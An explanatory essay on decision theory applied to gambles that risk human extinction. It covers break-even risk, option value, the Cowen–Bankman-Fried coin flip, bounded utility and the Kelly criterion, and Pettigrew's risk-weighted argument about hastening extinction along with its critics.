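# Gambles that risk human extinction: expected value, omission bias and the danger of doing nothing

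## How expected value handles a risk of extinction

Some decisions would probably improve human life but could also end it. Such a question arose before the first atomic test in 1945, and again with particle colliders, proposals to cool the planet with reflective aerosols, and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers and economists often analyse these decisions with expected value theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. An agent who follows the theory without further limits will accept some risk of human extinction if the gain is large enough. Most people refuse such gambles, and critics attribute this partly to a bias against causing harm by acting. The dispute is hardest to settle when doing nothing is also dangerous.

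In the simplest case, someone faces a single choice. They can carry on as before, or take a step that will probably improve the world but has a probability p of killing all humans, so that no later generations exist. The question is how large p can be before refusing is better.

### Expected value and utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values come from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry and unburdened scores 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If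 the scores are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now the better option, worth 4.4 against 4. The choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. In the case of extinction, people mostly disagree about how large these differences are.

Twice as much of something may not be twice as good. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra ducat matters less to a person the richer he already is, so a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper could not. The pauper's refusal is an example of risk aversion, which means preferring a safer option to a gamble of equal or somewhat higher expected value. Standard theory explains it with a utility function in which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. It is open to dispute whether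 this explains every reasonable form of caution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the standard account.

A utility function can also be bounded, meaning that it has a ceiling no outcome can exceed. One argument for bounded utility comes from the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Every possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. Diminishing returns to money can make the game's expected utility finite, but it is infinite again if the prizes are in units of utility. Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility ought to be bounded, which would keep it finite in both cases. In gambles that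 risk extinction, a ceiling limits how good a prize anyone can offer.

### The break-even risk

Let V(success) be the value of the future if the step goes well, V(refuse) the value of the future if nobody takes it, and let extinction count as zero. Accepting the gamble is worth (1 − p) × V(success) + p × 0. Setting this equal to V(refuse) and solving for p gives the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which the two options have equal expected value:

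p* = 1 − V(refuse) / V(success)

Below p* an agent who maximises expected value accepts, and above it the same agent refuses.

| The gamble | V(refuse) | V(success) | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success doubles all value | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Success adds 10% | 1 | 1.1 | about 9% |
| Success adds 10%; refusing carries a 5% chance of extinction | 0.95 | 1.1 | about 14% |
| Success adds 0.1% to the value of a very long future | 1 | 1.001 | about 0.1% |

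The answer depends on how large the gain is relative to what is staked, on what refusing leads to and, less obviously, on whose lives are included in V. The third row also assumes that success removes the 5% danger. If the danger persists after a successful step, it lowers both values in the same proportion and p* returns to about 9%.

The break-even risk depends as much on the shape of the utility function as on the size of the prize. Suppose success doubles the quantity of good things in the world, but utility rises only with the square root of that quantity. V(success) is then about 1.41, and the break-even risk drops from 50% to 29%. If utility is bounded and the world without the gamble is already at 90% of the ceiling, no prize can raise p* above 10%. If utility has no ceiling, a prize a thousand times as valuable as the present course would justify a chance of extinction of up to 99.9%.

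Why zero? Most models add up the welfare of whoever is alive, and after extinction there is nobody to add. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of extinction risk, sets the population at zero from the date of extinction onwards, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, class extinction with any equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The number itself is only a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding the same constant to every utility never changes which option comes out ahead. The zero does, however, fix what "doubling" means: success lies twice as far above extinction as refusal does. If extinction has some other value, V(extinct), on the same scale, the formula becomes

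p* = (V(success) − V(refuse)) / (V(success) − V(extinct))

Someone who thinks the deaths of eight billion people are bad in addition to the loss of the future might value extinction at −0.5, which lowers the break-even risk for a doubling from 50% to 40%. Someone who expects other intelligent life to make up for part of the loss might value extinction at +0.5, which raises the break-even risk from 50% to 67%.

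This second possibility is one reason why definitions in the field differ. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, so human extinction alone would not automatically qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value. A gamble that might lead to permanent misery needs a separate term in the calculation, because the value of such a future could be well below zero.

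### Whose future counts

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives. The two views can give very different answers about the same gamble. Suppose that success would double the value of the remaining lives of everyone now alive without affecting later generations, and that those remaining lives currently make up one thousandth of all future value. On the person-affecting view, success is worth 2, compared with 1 for not gambling, so the break-even risk of extinction is 50%. On the impersonal view, success is worth 1.001, compared with 1 for not gambling, so the break-even risk is about 0.1%.

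*The Paradox of Doom* has a formal version of this. In its model, an individual survives each period with probability (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the risk of extinction and m is the ordinary death rate. For a dynasty that cares equally about its descendants, the corresponding factor also includes (1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If m is 1% a year and M is 0.1%, the risk of extinction increases an individual's risk of death by only about a tenth. For a dynasty whose births offset its ordinary deaths, extinction is the only remaining risk.

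People alive today may account for far less than a thousandth of the value at stake. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. His illustration, reproduced in a forum post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*, gives a 1% chance to an estimate of 10^52 future lives, which makes the expected number 10^50. Against that total, doubling the value of eight billion lives would justify practically no risk of extinction, roughly one in 10^40.

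That conclusion also assumes that success would improve only a small part of the future. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which tells people acting for the impartial good to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the rule, arguing that many other interventions rival risk reduction in expected value. The same research group's *Against Maxipok* traces the rule's appeal to an assumption that nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. If survival could instead lead to a mediocre future or to one twice as good, and the gamble would decide which, then the break-even risk is again 50%, even counting every future generation. Counting future people therefore makes p* small only when the benefit goes mainly to the present.

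Discounting, which gives later welfare less weight, reduces the expected loss from extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that, without discounting, no finite gain can compensate for extinction, because a future in which humans never die out has infinite value and any future that ends has finite value. With a positive discount rate, it adds, early gains can outweigh extinction at some later date. At 1% a year, welfare five hundred years from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as welfare today, and most of the impersonal stake disappears.

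### What refusing leads to

The 5% in the third row of the table is a background risk, a danger that continues while people refuse or postpone the gamble. The probability p is a transition risk, a one-off danger from taking the gamble itself. Background risk accumulates over time. If the yearly risk is a constant δ, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−δt), which approaches zero as t grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that standing still forever at any constant positive risk makes catastrophe certain.

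How fast the danger mounts depends on the yearly risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, a cumulative risk of 5% takes more than 44,000 years to build up, compared with 51 years at 0.1% a year. No comparable record exists for man-made dangers, so a figure such as 0.1% is a judgement, and the expected-value calculation can depend heavily on it. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. If a successful step cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, it could expect about 10,000, and on an impersonal, undiscounted count the break-even risk would be 90% even if life became no better.

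In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise the growing number of economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that where a risky technology already exists, further development can also lower risk by bringing safety technologies sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for more protection. This argument does not support a risky step that leaves the background risk unchanged, and a step that adds a new continuing danger is worse.

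The formula gives a 5% chance of extinction the same weight whether it follows from acting or from refusing to act. Many people weigh the two differently. Omission bias is the habit of judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting, when nothing relevant justifies the difference. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments on vaccination choices. Consequentialists hold that causing a harm ("doing") is no worse than failing to prevent it ("allowing"). *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that their opponents almost universally disagree. If the opponents can defend their position, some refusals that look biased are not.

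### Waiting as a third option

The choice so far has been between acting now and never acting, but a decision-maker can often wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify some restriction of a project. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model with a tract of wild land that a planner may develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and the future benefits of leaving the land wild are unknown. A planner who will learn nothing more can only compare the average benefits of developing and preserving the land, and choose the larger. A planner who will learn the actual benefits by waiting can choose the better use in each possible case. The average benefit of those choices is at least as high as the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option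 value, which the planner loses by developing the land now.

In their partly hypothetical example, the tract contains a wild grass that might yield a perennial corn. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should wait unless developing now brings at least that much more in immediate benefits than preserving the tract. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

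The same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose success adds 10% and the best estimate of p is 5%. Acting now is worth 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, against 1 for refusing, so accepting is better under the simple formula. But suppose the 5% averages a 90% chance that the step is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that it has a 50% risk of causing extinction. Someone who could find out first would go ahead only in the safe case, and that plan is worth 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.09. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general rule that acting at once is best only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the value of learning plus the value of simply being able to act later. In this example the advantage is 0.045 and the other two values are 0.045 each, so waiting is better.

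Waiting is better, however, only if the delay does little harm. If success would end the background risk, each year of delay exposes people to a danger they could have avoided, and extinction from that danger is as irreversible as extinction from the step. Leaving aside the loss from enjoying the gain later, waiting in the example has the higher expected value until the risk accumulated during the delay reaches about 4%. That leaves 42 years for research if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about four if it is 1%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies models of this trade-off to AI and compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

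For delay to have option value, it must also provide information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says there is nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on developing the land, which suits their case because botanists can study a wild grass without ploughing it up. If taking a step is the only way to discover whether it is fatal, the option value of delay is zero.

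## The coin flip for the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who planned to give most of his money away. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried accepts Cowen's description of him as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce. He also agrees that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means treating a gamble as exactly as good as a certain outcome with the same expected value. Cowen then proposes a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asks whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

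Bankman-Fried did not refuse, but he first checked that the two Earths would be in "noninteracting universes". If they shared a universe, people from the first might eventually have colonised the second anyway, and duplicating the Earth would not double the value. He also wondered how a player could know the offer was genuine, but set that doubt aside. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

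If one Earth counts as 1 and extinction as 0, a single flip is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and refusing is worth 1. The break-even risk for a doubling is 50%, and the risk here is 49%. Because the margin is so thin, the caveat about separate universes matters a great deal. If refusing leaves even a 2% chance that humans would one day fill the second planet themselves, refusing is also worth 1.02.

The result also requires an impersonal view. A second Earth in another universe would not benefit the people on this one, so on a person-affecting view, winning the gamble is no better than refusing it, and no risk of extinction is acceptable.

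### The remark at the sentencing

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend and the former head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at the trial. She said he had told her he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it "twice as good", according to Weiss (2023), or "more than twice as good", according to The Block's *Inside the trial*. The difference matters for a risk-neutral player, because at exactly twice as good, flipping a fair coin has the same expected value as refusing, and he has a reason to flip only if the prize is better than that.

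Judge Lewis Kaplan returned to this testimony when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. According to Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*, he described a man who would gamble life and civilisation on a coin flip if the odds even imperceptibly favoured survival. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that he called this thinking a "leitmotif" in his view of the whole case. The defence lawyer had argued that his client acted without malice and made decisions "with math in his head". The prosecutor replied that such a man would commit the crime again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Kaplan similarly concluded that Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced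 to 25 years in prison* (2024). Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set the judge's words beside the podcast exchange. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

Kaplan's prediction about how one man would behave does not settle whether the reasoning about the coin is wrong. Being risk-neutral about welfare also does not justify fraud, and any honest calculation would include the roughly $8 billion that FTX's customers lost.

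### Playing again and again

The chance of surviving n flips is 0.51^n, and a player who survives them has 2^n Earths. The expected number of Earths is the product of the two, 1.02^n.

| Flips | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | about 1 in 17 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 |
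| 100 | less than 1 in 10^29 | about 10^30 | 7.24 |

One more flip always raises the expected value by 2%. A plan to stop after eleven flips therefore has a higher expected value than a plan to stop after ten, and the same holds for every later stopping point, so no stopping point is best. But a player who never stops will lose everything with probability one, because the chance of surviving n flips, 0.51^n, approaches zero as n grows. Never stopping is therefore worth nothing, which is less than refusing to play. A player who judges each flip separately by its expected value will never stop, and the game will last about two flips on average.

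In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin attributes the puzzle to scenarios of endless luck, which have probability zero but, she suggests, still enter into the expected value. A reader's comment under the essay corrects her, pointing out that outcomes with a combined probability of zero add nothing to an expected value. The expected value grows because of finite runs of luck. After any fixed number of flips, the case in which every flip is won still has some probability and contains all the value. If play never ends, the probability of that case falls to zero and no value is left.

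If Cowen allowed at most a hundred flips, an agent who maximises expected value without an upper bound would have a best plan again, which is to take all hundred. Nearly everyone would call that plan disastrous, because it would almost certainly leave nobody alive.

Cowen said the danger was that he could "St. Petersburg paradox" his guest into nonexistence. Nicolas Bernoulli proposed the St. Petersburg game in 1713. Its expected prize is infinite, but someone who pays 1,000 dollars to play comes out ahead only about once in 500 games. That player risks only the entry fee, and chance decides when the game ends. In Cowen's game, the player stakes everything each time and decides when to stop. In both games, more and more of the expected value comes from less and less likely outcomes.

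Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that, if the prizes are in units of utility, the St. Petersburg gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes, since each outcome is finite and the gamble's expected utility is infinite. Like Cowen's player, who never has a reason to stop, someone who wins any prize should therefore give it back in exchange for another game.

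### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to refuse is to deny that two Earths are worth twice as much as one. The first flip is a bad bet if two Earths are worth less than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as much as one. A player whose utility rises with the square root of the number of Earths counts two of them as 1.41 and refuses. But Cowen could then offer four Earths, which this player counts as 2, and that makes the flip worth taking. He can always find a large enough prize unless the player's utility function is bounded.

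A ceiling on value guarantees that the player will eventually stop, but not necessarily early. Suppose that x Earths are worth 1000x / (x + 999), so that one Earth is worth 1 and no number of Earths is worth more than 1,000. The player then takes the first five flips, with a 3.5% chance of surviving them all, and refuses the sixth. With a curve of this shape, the player refuses the first flip only if the ceiling is below 50 times the value of the present Earth.

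Beckstead and Thomas describe several problems with a ceiling. One is that events far away can change what people ought to do here. If civilisations in other galaxies are already flourishing, the universe may be close to the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of a billion very poor people would then add almost nothing. Another is extreme caution in some ordinary gambles. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the ceiling, and a person must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. A person with this utility function chooses the first, giving up an even chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

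A ceiling doesn't always discourage long shots, either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a happy past, though a far-fetched conspiracy theory holds that earlier generations forged them. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. The inhabitants may then have to choose a policy that helps a few people if the theory is true over one that helps everyone alive if it is false. All these problems get worse as the ceiling gets lower, and refusing the first flip requires a low ceiling.

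### Staking only part of one's wealth

The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth to stake on each of a series of favourable bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. Constantin derives it as follows. If each bet pays even money, a gambler who always stakes a share f multiplies current wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Wealth after many bets is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average term in that sum approaches its expected value. The best share in the long run is therefore the one that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after a single bet. If the gambler wins with probability p, that share is 2p − 1, which is 50% of wealth when p is 75% and 2% when p is 51%.

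After a thousand bets with a 51% chance of winning, the median Kelly bettor has about 1.22 times their starting wealth. Someone who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of about 400 million times what they started with, but will almost certainly end up with nothing.

In 2020 Bankman-Fried argued that the Kelly criterion suits people whose utility is logarithmic in money. He said his own was closer to linear because the global problems he cared about would take trillions of dollars to solve. Constantin objects that the criterion follows from wanting the most money in the long run, without any assumption about utility. She is right about the typical result, but someone who cares only about the average over all possible results does best by staking everything. She also argues that donations have diminishing returns, because a donor's first million can go to better projects than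 the last. This is a good reason for a philanthropist to be careful with money, but it doesn't apply to Cowen's game, because Cowen stipulates that the second Earth is as good as the first.

Nobody can stake 2% of the Earth. A species spread over fifty independent and equally good planets could stake one of them, but under Cowen's rules every flip puts every Earth at risk. The Kelly argument also relies on a long series of bets, so it doesn't apply to someone offered a single flip.

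A player could still apply the logarithm to the whole stake. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this player would have to refuse any gamble with any chance of extinction, however good the prize. If refusing also carried some risk of extinction, both options would score minus infinity and the player could not use the rule to choose between them.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no theory can avoid every problem of this kind. In their main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21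 chance of working, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

Someone who thinks every exchange is an improvement is reckless, meaning they would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Someone who at some point refuses even a slightly lower probability, no matter how much the prize grows, is timid. The remaining option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than water, then tea is better than water. Someone with these preferences could agree to every exchange and then want the original ticket back.

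A 49% chance of losing everything is not a slight risk, so refusing Cowen's offer does not make anyone timid. Better terms make the choice harder. Suppose each round carried a 0.1% risk of extinction and multiplied the number of Earths by ten. Many people who would refuse Cowen's flip might accept the first round, but after 693 rounds extinction would be more likely than survival. Anyone who accepts the first round needs a reason to stop at some later one, even though every round offers the same odds and the same tenfold gain.

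Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the prize, so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The new gamble seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After a thousand changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize has made up for a slightly lower probability, which contradicts a timid theory.

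Recklessness creates a further problem when infinite value is possible. If a small chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources searching for a source of infinite value, which it is almost certain does not exist. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found infinities confusing and that nobody had a good account of them, but he still considered them relevant, so he could not dismiss this problem as a mathematical curiosity.

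Constantin suggests treating sufficiently improbable events as impossible. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a player who plans the whole game in advance would take 17 flips, the most that keep the chance of survival above the threshold. A player who considers one flip at a time would never stop, because each flip's 51% chance of survival is far above the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas examine a more careful version, which ignores a gamble's extreme best and worst outcomes except to break ties. They find that, close to the threshold, a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in the number of lives saved. Rules that give worse outcomes extra weight can refuse Cowen's odds, but these too are reckless unless utility is bounded.

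Even someone who favours a ceiling on utility may end up with reckless preferences if they are unsure which moral theory is correct. They might combine the theories by expected utility, giving each a positive weight. Beckstead and Thomas show that if any of those theories is reckless, the combined preferences are normally reckless too, because adding a bounded utility function to an unbounded one gives an unbounded total. They acknowledge that this could equally be a reason to handle moral uncertainty in some other way.

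### Whether anyone can picture a doubling

Some people defend the flip by arguing that the thought experiment is misleading. Those who recoil from it may be weighing the death of everyone they know against a second planet they will never see, or a world where people are somewhat happier. A true doubling has to be as large a gain as extinction is a loss, and the loss includes everything humanity might have gone on to achieve. A prize of that size might be a world where nobody ages, people are far wiser, and serious suffering has almost disappeared. Defenders of the flip argue that a 51% chance of that is at least worth considering.

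Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that intuition may be unreliable here. Enormous payoffs are hard to comprehend, and people may be influenced by worries that would be sensible in real life, such as that someone is tricking them or that they have misread the evidence. Bankman-Fried raised such a worry when he asked how a player could know what was happening, and it would be a strong reason to refuse any actual offer.

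The defence is more convincing for the first flip than for the tenth. Winning ten flips would make the world 1,024 times as good, and nobody can describe such a world. If that is because there is a limit to how good a world can be, the player should eventually stop. If there is no limit, taking ten flips is still better in expectation than refusing, despite a 99.88% risk of extinction. That risk is much easier to understand than the prize is to imagine.

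The game also makes refusal perfectly safe, since a player who declines keeps one Earth for certain. If a player counts two Earths as 1.5 times as good as one, the flip is worth 0.51 × 1.5 = 0.765 times as much as keeping one Earth, so refusing is better. But if refusing also carried a risk of extinction, and winning the flip removed it, the same player would accept if that risk exceeded 23.5%.

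## A risk-averse donor and the choice between survival and extinction

Many people would refuse Cowen's coin flip even if they agreed that two Earths are twice as good as one. They would say that nobody should risk everything on odds like these. Expected value theory cannot account for this reason, because it can explain caution only by the shape of the utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for it. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, applied Buchak's theory to the survival of humanity and found that the theory can favour extinction.

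### Weighting outcomes by rank

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the calculation. First put the possible outcomes in order, from the worst, with utility u1, to the best, with utility un. The gamble is certain to give at least u1, so that amount counts in full. Then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

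REU = u1 + r(P(at least u2)) × (u2 − u1) + … + r(P(at least un)) × (un − un−1)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse and gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability.

In Cowen's game the worst outcome is worth 0, and the player has a 51% chance of improving on it by getting two Earths. With r(p) = p², the flip is worth 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52, while refusing is worth 1. The break-even risk for a doubling is 29%, the same as with square-root utility, and the player would again accept the flip if the prize were four Earths.

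The usual argument for putting caution into r, and not only into the utility function, comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A lottery has 100 numbered tickets. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. They also tend to prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 to one that pays $1 million on tickets 90 to 100, where both pay nothing on the other tickets. Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option a person picks, so they cannot affect a comparison of expected utilities. On tickets 90 to 100, the two pairs offer the same choice, so no utility function for money can produce both preferences. Buchak's theory can produce both if, for example, r(p) = p² and $5 million is twice as good as $1 million. The certain $1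 million then has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.990, while in the second pair the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.020 and the chance of $1 million 0.012.

### Pettigrew's donor

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022, published in *The Monist* in 2024), Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep a large sum of money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the future, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Both charities are fictional. The donor is a total hedonist, who measures the value of the world by the pleasure in it minus the pain.

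One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. In the best future, 10 billion people live like this at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10^19 units. In the worst future, the same number live in unremitting pain for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy, for a total of −10^19. Extinction within a century falls between these, as does a broad category of futures that are mediocre, or happy but shorter. The table gives the utility Pettigrew assigns to each future, its probability if the donor does nothing, and its resulting contribution to the total under expected utility and under r(p) = p^1.5.

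| Future | Utility | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.32 trillion |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 99% | +0.10 trillion | +0.10 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
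| Total | | | +99 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

Either charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion, each by about one part in 99,000. A donor who maximises expected utility should give to the Happy Future Fund because doing so adds about a billion units, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion. Pettigrew compares the gain with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about 7,000 years of life.

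The function r(p) = p^1.5 describes a moderately cautious person, who thinks an even chance of 100 units is about as good as 35 units for certain. This person gives the long happy future a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million, which is less than a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable future has a 99.99999% chance of being avoided, so its weight is 1 minus r(0.9999999), or about 1.5 in 10 million, which is one and a half times its probability. The total is now negative, so even certain extinction would be better than carrying on.

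Giving to the Quiet End Foundation makes all three surviving futures slightly less likely. The donor gains about 15 million units from the lower chance of misery, and loses about 5 million from the lower chance of the happy future and 1.5 million from the lower chance of the mediocre one. This is a net gain of about 9 million over doing nothing. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has the opposite effects and leaves the donor about 9 million worse off.

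A simple rule gives roughly the same answer. Let q be the probability of the happy future, s the probability of the miserable one, and r(p) = p^k. If the two futures are equally far from zero and the mediocre one contributes little, hastening extinction scores better whenever q^k is less than s. For a risk-neutral donor, k is 1, so this happens only if the miserable future is more likely than the happy one. For the cautious donor, it can happen even when the miserable future is a hundred times less likely, but only because the happy future is so unlikely. If q were 1% and s were 1 in 10,000, the ratio would be the same, but the cautious donor would pay for survival.

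### Whose attitude to risk

Pettigrew draws two conclusions. The first is that donors who are at least moderately risk-averse ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation, if total hedonism is correct and people may apply their own attitude to risk to moral choices. The second is that all donors ought to do so, including those who like taking risks. This requires the further principle that a choice which could harm other people should reflect those people's attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious.

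Pettigrew supports this principle with the case of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. If the leader falls there, she will pull everyone down with her. All eight agree about the odds and how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader knows this and has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although most of the group would accept the risk.

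Under Buchak's own, stricter principle, someone who doesn't know another person's attitude to risk should choose as if that person had the most cautious reasonable attitude. She puts the limit of reasonable caution at roughly five times as much concern for the worse half of the outcomes as for the better half. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she argues on this basis that climate policy should give more weight to worse consequences, while still giving some to better ones. Pettigrew objects that her principle would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would reject it. He would consider how likely each attitude is, then give the cautious ones somewhat more weight. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks this approach may be enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

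### Disputing the numbers and the values

The first conclusion depends heavily on the probability of a miserable future. With Pettigrew's other figures and an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is better if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million. It is also better if the probability of the happy future is above about 1 in 50,000, only twice his figure. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two. A billion years of universal misery may be even less likely than he assumes, because people in constant pain might end their lives, and rulers with enough control to prevent this could probably make their subjects content instead. But the victims might not be human. Pettigrew points out that average human welfare has risen over recent centuries, while livestock have become more numerous and much worse off.

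In his tests of the model, the Quiet End Foundation remains ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction and however much the donation changes it. If both charities also spend money on improving the future in case humanity survives, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes it for a donor with an exponent of 1.5. For a donor with an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead when this work makes the happy future 18 times as likely relative to the miserable one.

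Others reject total hedonism. If art and science are valuable beyond the pleasure they give, they make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that this reverses the ranking if it multiplies the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5 for an exponent of 1.5, or more than about 8 for an exponent of 1.6. The existence of intelligent beings might also be good in itself, however they live. Pettigrew doubts this, because he thinks people value humanity for what it could achieve, and in the miserable future it achieves none of that. He responds similarly to the suggestion that people owe it to their ancestors to continue the species, arguing that those ancestors wanted humanity to continue in a way they would consider good.

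Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raise a more practical objection. Even a donor whose overriding aim is to prevent a miserable future could fund a third kind of project, such as work against permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the probability of misery equally, one that makes a happy or mediocre future more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. They also doubt that peaceful extinction is possible. Almost everyone would have to give up having children, so any attempt to bring about extinction would probably involve violence or disaster, and the survivors could be left with the miserable future the donor wanted to prevent. This is a strong objection to acting on Pettigrew's argument, but it doesn't show that the donor in his model, where peaceful extinction is possible, has made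 a mistake.

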